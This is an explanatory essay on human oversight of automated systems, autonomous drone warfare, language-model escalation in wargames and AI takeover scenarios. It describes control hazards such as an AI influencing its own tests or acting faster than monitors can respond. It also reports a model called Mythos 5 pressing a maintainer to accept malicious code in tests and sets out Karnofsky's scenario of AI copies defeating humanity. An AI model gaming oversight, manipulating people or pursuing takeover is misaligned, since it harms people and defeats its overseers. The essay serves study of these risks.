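If 10,000 robots each make one decision an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every decision requires about 83 people on duty at any time. Covering those positions day and night takes about 350 people working 40-hour weeks, which a large firm could afford. If each robot needs a decision every minute, the number on duty rises to 5,000, or one reviewer for every two robots, and the firm would save little by using robots.

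Even 83 is too few in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly. A team of 84 can handle 168 requests a minute, and about 167 arrive. If a power cut makes 2,000 robots ask for help at once, much as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco, the team can handle only about one extra request a minute and needs 25 hours to clear the backlog. A team of 100 would need one hour. Good oversight therefore depends on extra staff, whose jobs are easy to cut because they seem unnecessary on an ordinary day.

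A firm that would have to pay 5,000 reviewers will probably have software send only the doubtful cases to people. If the software sends them 1% of the 600,000 hourly decisions, 50 reviewers are enough. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is dangerous and the software flags nine in ten of those. The reviewers then see an average of between five and six dangerous decisions an hour among 6,000 cases. Each reviewer sees one about every nine hours, after approving more than a thousand harmless ones.

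### Trusting the machine

People are bad at overseeing machines. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, the people relying on it noticed the event about 59% of the time. People without the computer noticed the same events about 97% of the time with the same gauges.

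People also detect failures less often in machines that seldom fail, according to research reviewed in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching errors, though the improvement may still be worthwhile. If the machine's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while the supervisor's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the errors that get through fall from 2 to 0.6 per 10,000 decisions. The gain disappears if the firm then gives the machine much more dangerous work and still relies on the supervisor to catch 80% of its errors.

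Governments often rely on people to oversee the algorithms they use. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid blame. In one of his examples, London police officers checking a face-recognition system judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. He also found that automation bias persists after training.

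Time pressure adds to the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who oversee Gmail's spam protection have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule. His evidence comes largely from judgements about people, where the right answer is often unclear. Deciding whether to stop a robot that is rolling towards a staircase is easier, provided someone is watching it.

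### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
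| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman, but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, then holds back its brakes for a second so that the operator can act | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer away |

The operator was streaming a video and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, so the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for making such distraction likely and doing little to compensate for it. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second operator from its test cars. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. To avoid radar interference, it had also switched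 off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. That system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 Volvo simulations, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to be prepared for people who did. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even with no deaths in that many trips, the true rate could be as high as about one death every 17,000 trips. This follows from a general rule that if an event has not happened in n trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After so many uneventful trips, operators also come to expect that nothing will happen.

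Uber later brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The investigators thought this began to address the problem but had no results showing how well it worked.

### Fifteen seconds of trading

Even an attentive supervisor can do little if machines finish acting before a person can respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. The standard account is the regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). That afternoon, when the market was already nervous, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, worth over $4 billion (Chilton, *Crash Cart*, 2010). According to the report, as quoted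 in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In about fifteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading counted as volume, which signaled the selling program to sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing. The main share indices, already down more than 4%, fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reprints the regulators' summary.

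An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. No supervisor could have kept up with trading at that speed, but the pause gave buyers time to come back. SEC testimony later that month described a similar remedy that pauses trading in an individual share when its price moves too far.

### Accidents as failures of control

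Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote that the flash crash had no single culprit. A fault tree is poorly suited to such accidents because it usually traces harm back to parts that failed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is based on a theory developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from the control loop instead.

In STPA, a controller (a person, a team or a program) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, its belief about what the process is doing. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, work out when each command would be unsafe, and look for why that might happen.

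A command can be unsafe in four ways. The parcel firm's operators might fail to send the remote stop command when they should, or send it when stopping does harm, as they did outside the hospital. They might also send it too late, or lift it before anyone has fixed the fault.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a wrong process model. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. Boeing assumed that pilots unfamiliar with MCAS could deal with a malfunction, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the company had counted on pilots reacting within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

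A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people and an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March killed 157, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that the MCAS flight-control software existed. Boeing made wrong assumptions about the pilots, who themselves misunderstood how the aircraft worked. Like Uber, Boeing relied on people as a safeguard without checking that they could do the job.

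Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. They go round the loop and ask what could go wrong at each point:

- The controller's safety rules may be missing, out of date or too slow.
- The controller may be wrong about the AI's goals, or may think it more or less capable than it is.
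- The AI may ignore a command, even for a good reason, such as seeing that obedience would be dangerous.
- Feedback may be late or false, or the AI may treat the real controller as an impostor.

The characterisation is a set of prompts for safety engineers and has no estimates of how likely each failure is. It also covers only a simple loop in which people control a system containing AI, so it leaves out groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

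*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight hazards at a typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. The examples below are simpler than the paper's, and several come from outside software.

| Hazard | Plain example |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | An agent asked to correct a web page can also delete the customer records |
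| People use the AI's output without effective independent checks | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its work and approves it without testing anything |
| Only automated filters decide what warnings people see | A program hides the one alarm that mattered among thousands it considers harmless |
| Safeguards don't match the AI's abilities | A firm installs a cleverer planner and keeps the alarms it tuned for the old one |
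| The task goes beyond what anyone has tested the AI on | A robot tested in dry warehouses has to deliver parcels in snow |
| The AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | An agent changes hundreds of files before the first alert reaches a person |
| The AI influences the tests or monitoring that judge it | An agent writes the tests that its own program has to pass |
| Other systems depend on the AI, so nobody can safely stop it or undo its work | A hospital has no other way to deliver medicines if it switches off its robots |

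Carlucci and colleagues worked from published documents, so these are hazards to look for, not findings about any company. They deliberately don't rank the hazards and admit other analysts would probably have made a different list.

In the monitoring they describe, people look at flagged cases about 30 minutes after an agent's session ends, and some sessions last a day. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in those 30 minutes, and more than 8,800 from the start of a day-long session, before anyone reviews them. Some companies also use automatic filters that block risky actions immediately, but then people depend on the filter to recognise the risk.

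### How oversight wears away

Good oversight can also decay through a series of reasonable decisions, none of them meant to weaken it. Suppose someone grants an agent an exception to open a folder it needs for a task, and nobody removes the exception afterwards. An engineer deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. The amount of work to review doubles, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published frameworks don't specify who keeps the access rules up to date, and that reviewers check individual changes without considering their combined effect. Revoking a permission may not work either, because the agent may still hold a credential issued under the old rules.

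Oversight suffers most when the same pressure weakens every check. If four independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous actions, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each catches only 70%, about one in 123 gets through, which is 81 times as many. Both figures assume that the checks fail independently. When busy staff relax all four for the same kind of task, the checks fail together, which is a common-mode failure, and even more dangerous actions will probably get through.

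Supervisors' skills can decay as well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that when designers automate routine work, operators get little practice but are still expected to take over when something unusual happens. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this decay among doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

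### The price of switching off

A supervisor who notices a danger, understands it and has a working stop button may still hesitate to press it. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the harm if it is, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

pL > C

Suppose that stopping a fleet for a day costs $2 million and an accident would cost $50 million. The firm should stop the fleet if the chance that an alarm is real is above 4%. Once shops and hospitals depend on the fleet, a day's stoppage may cost $20 million, which raises the threshold to 40%. If the firm also expects to pay for only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 80%, and it would keep the fleet running even if an alarm were 75% likely to be real.

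Barrett and colleagues describe several kinds of dependence. A company may need the revenue, a public service may have no replacement, powerful investors may object, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project. They argue for this but don't measure it. Waymo's pauses in San Francisco show that a firm can stop a fleet, though other taxis were presumably available to passengers there.

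### Are accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for recovery. Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

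He also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. They must leave people on the spot free to improvise because the systems are complex, but must also have everyone follow central orders exactly because the systems are tightly coupled.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with surprisingly few disasters. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can halt a landing. The crews therefore seemed to combine central control with local discretion, which Perrow considered incompatible. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories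 against the record of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's fitted it better.

The flash crash supports Perrow, since ordinary trading programs produced it together. Uber's crash gives more support to the Berkeley group, because a second operator or a supervisor who watched the recordings might well have prevented it. But aircraft carriers are a poor guide to how well people will supervise AI. Their crews practise the same manoeuvres on familiar aircraft for years, while an AI company can replace its model overnight and leave supervisors with experience of a system no longer in use. Perrow's theory does allow for safer designs, because a system's coupling can be changed. The five-second trading pause loosened the market's coupling long enough to stop the fall in prices.

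### Competition

High-reliability organisations also need money for training and spare staff, and competition can lead them to cut both. Pressure to match the A320neo, a new aircraft from its rival Airbus, led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST. The regulator should have resisted this pressure but did not, and the congressional report called its oversight "grossly insufficient". The role of competition is less clear in Uber's case. The company removed the second operator after installing a tablet that simplified the job, and the investigators did not attribute that decision to competition.

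The evidence about human oversight at AI companies in 2026 is mixed. The published documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied allow a senior official to authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. They don't name anyone responsible for restricting a model already in use, though companies may have such a person without saying so. However, Californian law requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

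OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, while AISI's staff stopped a test within an hour of an alert in July. This contrast fits the idea that competition weakens oversight, since AISI has no product to sell, but the two alerts also differed in other ways.

Better evidence would include how long staff take to act on an alert, how many permission exceptions are still open, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to give an auditor detailed figures like these in confidence and publish summaries. Current regulation generally doesn't require this disclosure, so outsiders who read a company's safety policy can't measure whether its daily checks are getting stricter or looser.

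## What changes when the machines are weapons?

An armed drone has all three ingredients. It is a mobile machine built to destroy things, its software does more and more of the steering, and the enemy tries hard to cut it off from its operator. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Civilian robots are commonly designed to stop when they lose contact, as Baidu's cars reportedly did when they lost contact with their servers, but the makers of a military drone often want it to continue and strike a target.

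### The Slaughterbots argument

The best-known warning about such weapons is *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film from November 2017. In it, a salesman shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film, says at the end that the drones only combine and miniaturise existing technologies. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017), he guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce them in under two years, partly because they would be useful even if they worked only half the time.

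His main worry was scale, which World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already called the chief strategic effect of autonomous weapons. If an attacker has D drones and P pilots, and each pilot can handle k drones, the number that can attack at once is

A = min(D, kP)

If each drone needs its own pilot, an attacker with 10,000 drones and 50 pilots can use only 50 drones at once, but if the drones need no pilots, all 10,000 can attack. Russell conceded that someone with a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them.

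Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied to the film in IEEE Spectrum that December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reproduces the opening of his reply, which calls the film good propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed and that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. But he thought the film depended on four doubtful assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would be unable to keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He added that chicken wire could defeat the film's drones.

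Russell and three colleagues answered in January 2018, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. They pointed out that the small Switchblade attack drone was already in mass production and that the US Air Force had released 103 unarmed micro-drones from three fighter jets. On defences, they cited the Blitz, when British countermeasures against German bombers were at most 1.5% effective after nine months and 40,000 sorties. They expected the drones to become cheaper than AK-47s, which would let groups without an army attack on the scale of a state.

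### What the drone war has shown

Scharre was right that defences exist. Ukraine says it stopped about 83% of the roughly 1,900 long-range drones that Russia launched between 22 and 28 November 2026, including 77% of the jet-powered ones and 91% of the slower ones (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). It also claims to have stopped 7,225 of 7,947 smaller Molniya and Lancet drones, about 91%, in one week (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*). These are a combatant's own figures, and the long-range total includes decoys. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) gives lower averages for the autumn, about 80% for ordinary long-range drones and 60–70% for jet-powered ones, but even these are far above the Blitz figure.

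The danger to people on the ground, though, depends on how many drones get through. If N drones attack and the defence stops a share q, N(1 − q) get through. With N at 1,900 and q at 83%, that is about 320. Raising q to 91% would nearly halve that number, but the attacker could cancel the improvement by launching nearly twice as many drones. Ukraine also achieves its rates with aircraft, missiles, jammers, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones that are already in place, and a city at peace has very few of these defences.

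Jamming, one of the cheapest defences against drones, is also becoming less effective. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that in July 2026 Ukrainians recovered a Russian Molniya drone with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Such a drone has no radio link to jam, and most Ukrainian detectors miss it because they work by picking up control signals. Chicken wire would still protect the places it covers.

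Russell's side was right about the number of drones that could be supplied. *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%* reports that Ukraine flew over 304,000 drone missions in one month, apparently November 2025. Russia was seeking half a million first-person-view drones a month. A pilot flies this kind of drone by watching video from its camera. But most of these drones still had pilots, and armies bought them mainly to attack soldiers, vehicles and equipment. Scharre's first doubt has held up so far, because no government is known to have mass-produced tiny drones for killing civilians in large numbers.

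Controlling the parts would be difficult. Nvidia confirmed that a computer found in a Russian drone was its Jetson Orin, which it sells to students, developers and start-ups, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. Nvidia doesn't sell the computers directly to Russia, but they are available through resellers. Russell argued in 2017 that a treaty could still keep large quantities of finished weapons off the market, as the chemical weapons treaty does, even though individuals could make a few.

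There is no well-documented case of terrorists launching a large autonomous swarm, which supports Scharre's last two points. The closest precedent is a state operation in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian airfields and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. When some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026). The operation took planning that few terrorist groups could match, but it showed that attackers can bypass a country's border defences by launching from inside.

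Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has revived the film's thesis. He argues that battlefield drones need human help mainly to tell enemies from friends, and that an attacker who doesn't care whom he kills can skip that step. A reader commenting on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* replies that anyone willing to kill indiscriminately already has gas, bombs and sieges, and that most armies want to spare at least some of the people in an area. The reader makes a good case that most states have little use for such a weapon, but the argument is less reassuring about a state that wants a cheap means of terror, or a group that such a state supplies.

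Drones can damage vital services without any of this. LB.ua reports that the threat of Russian strikes cut traffic through the ports around Odesa from about 400 ships in July 2026 to fewer than ten in September. Shipowners had reason to stay away whether a person or a program was aiming. A collapse of services may therefore be a more realistic drone catastrophe at present than the film's massacres, and it depends more on the number of drones than on their autonomy.

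### How autonomous are the drones?

The final attack is the step that software has most clearly taken over. Typically, a person marks a target on the video and the drone then follows it, even if jamming breaks the link. In September 2026, Ukraine tested this with drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit the target at least twice in three attempts, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

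That was not a demanding standard. If a drone hits with probability p, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits its target half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and six passes out of seven is about what one would expect from drones that hit three times in four. The test also didn't measure whether the drones could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. Still, *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

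Software also does some of the navigation when satellite signals fail, by comparing camera images with stored maps. It is harder to establish whether software chooses targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by Dnes.bg says that the same model has an operator on a satellite link, and that software finishes the attack if the link fails. The two accounts may accurately describe different missions.

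The ministry says a human decides on the use of force. That could mean a person decides to attack a particular truck, or decides to launch a drone towards a road where the drone will pick the truck. In the second case, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon even though a person approved the launch.

In the best-documented fatal case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. Investigators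 based this conclusion on the onboard computer, the lack of communication antennas on recovered drones, and the recognition software, which was unencrypted and still readable according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

The physical evidence is good, but the investigators relied on Ukrainian officers and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees the strike. Several headlines used the phrase "guided entirely by AI", which is an exaggeration because people chose the place. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies quoted by Newsbeast, also says the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage.

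| Step | Usual practice in late 2026 | Furthest reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | People | People |
| Getting there | A pilot, or a programmed route with software correcting it | Software, with no radio link |
| Choosing the target | A person marks it on a screen | Software, within the chosen area |
| Final attack | A pilot, or increasingly software | Software |

In July, a Ukrainian defence adviser said that both sides were in the early stages of testing drones that choose their own targets in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. By December, the analyst Rob Lee was saying that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that their target recognition still made many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). One expert in UNN's *Without GPS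 and constant communication* expects drones to keep human operators for years, because a drone that drifts off course on a 200-kilometre flight could attack its own side or civilians.

Human operators can remain in place while each controls more drones, which raises k in the formula above. *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті* describes a British test of eight quadcopters in which two scouted ahead, the others tracked a mock armoured column, and one operator authorised the simulated strike. A person who gives one authorisation for eight drones has to rely heavily on what the software has identified.

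### Wars that speed up by themselves

Two automated forces could also start or widen a fight that neither government wants. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010.

Suppose each side's system answers an attack with r times as much force. After n replies, the force in use is

F = F₀rⁿ

If r is 0.9, the exchange dies out. If r is 1.2 and the systems reply every ten seconds, the force grows about 237-fold over the 30 replies that fit into the five minutes a commander needs to work out what is going on. Neither side has to be aggressive for this to happen. If both intend to match each attack exactly but their sensors overestimate it by 20%, r is still 1.2.

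A real border clash would not grow this smoothly, because stocks of weapons would run down and most weapons take time to arrive. No such war has happened. But the remedy that worked in 2010 would be hard to copy. A futures exchange could impose a five-second pause because all the trades passed through it, and nobody has that kind of control over two opposing armies.

The best real-world evidence comes from friendly-fire incidents. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify what its radar detects and can recommend a launch or, in automatic mode, carry it out. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three such incidents with allied aircraft in under two weeks.

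On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The system that should have identified the plane as friendly did not work. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody died.

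On 2 April, false signs of an incoming ballistic missile led an officer to order launchers made ready. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. A crew that had seen the system perform almost perfectly would have no reason to expect so many of its alarms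 to be false.

The Tornado and Hornet cases show automation bias and mode confusion, both familiar failures of oversight. The F-16 case comes closest to a flash war, because one machine's radar set off another machine's warning and a man acted on it within moments. It went no further because both sides belonged to the same coalition and could talk to each other, whereas two enemies might each take the other's explanation for a trick.

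### Language models as national leaders

Faster weapons pressure the people in command to decide faster too, and some may ask AI for advice. Researchers have tested what language models do when the models make the decisions themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, each leader chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a government would have been very unlikely to use.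 All five models are now obsolete, so the study mainly shows that earlier models had this problem.

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

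At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave in, though some reduced the violence. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks, which aim to destroy a country, were rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, which matters because faster weapons impose deadlines.

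Twenty of the 21 games turned nuclear, but the sample is small, and the true rate for such games could plausibly be as low as 76%. A larger doubt is how well the games represent real crises. Payne made nuclear weapons an option in every scenario and had no human players in the same scenarios for comparison. Models may also treat a simulated war as fiction and act differently than they would in a real one. The studies are fairly good evidence that safety training doesn't make models reluctant to escalate in a simulated crisis, but poor evidence about the chance of a real nuclear war, especially as no government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons.

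### Who may set the limits?

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. *Don't fear the robopocalypse* (Crowder, 2018) reports that Scharre led the group that drafted it. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't ban the weapons or define "appropriate". A commander could therefore argue that approving a search area was enough.

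In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed publicly over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

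On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

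The speed of OpenAI's agreement suggests that one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when rivals are available. A refusal would also do little about the weapons now in use. The drone in Zaporizhzhia needed only a small image-recognition program, the kind developers typically train on thousands of pictures, and no company like Anthropic had to agree to supply it.

International rules would apply more widely, but they don't exist yet. The main talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty soon. The United States, Russia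 and Israel opposed it, and Russian procedural objections had forced organisers to cancel several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The new mandate lets government experts recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty remains possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In 2017 Russell said a ban within ten years was less likely than not and named Russia as the most likely obstacle, and he looks right about both.

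He also suggested a partial ban that would cover weapons aimed at people and might leave out submarine and aerial combat. The Red Cross similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting humans would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*, but it might not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because its software was apparently looking for a propane tank.

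## Does an AI need robots to cause a catastrophe?

An armed drone has to reach its target to do any harm, but an AI that can send messages and spend money may not need a machine of its own, because it can act through networks or get people to act for it. Some writers on AI risk think an internet connection is enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe, while others think people can stay in charge as long as AI has no body.

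### Other people's hands

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists the fear of robots as a misconception. The institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, argues that a misaligned superhuman AI would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It could outsmart the financial markets and then pay or manipulate people, who might never learn what they were working on. The institute compares this to the way people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. But people control tigers with fences and tranquilliser darts, which somebody had to make, and an AI without a body would have to rely on others for that kind of physical work.

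In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He set aside the question of why they might turn on people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the company that trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

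The estimated number of copies depends on guesses about what such a system would cost to train and run. Karnofsky also expects companies to connect AI systems to robots and weapons because it is profitable, and he imagines hostile systems eventually making their own military equipment. His argument shows that an AI might start a catastrophe without robot bodies, but not that it could complete one without them.

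Robots are also missing from much of the recent public discussion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published after an Anthropic researcher had warned about extinction, lists new biological or chemical weapons and huge attacks on infrastructure. An attack on a power grid could take place entirely through networks, but somebody has to make a biological or chemical weapon and transport it.

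An AI could pay people for such work, persuade them or coerce them. Paying them would look ordinary, since couriers already take orders from an app without meeting whoever is behind it. In the British tests, Mythos 5 tried persuasion when it pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

That refusal points to the main weakness of acting through people. If a plan needs n people, and each has an independent chance p of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is

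P(no alarm) = (1 − p)ⁿ

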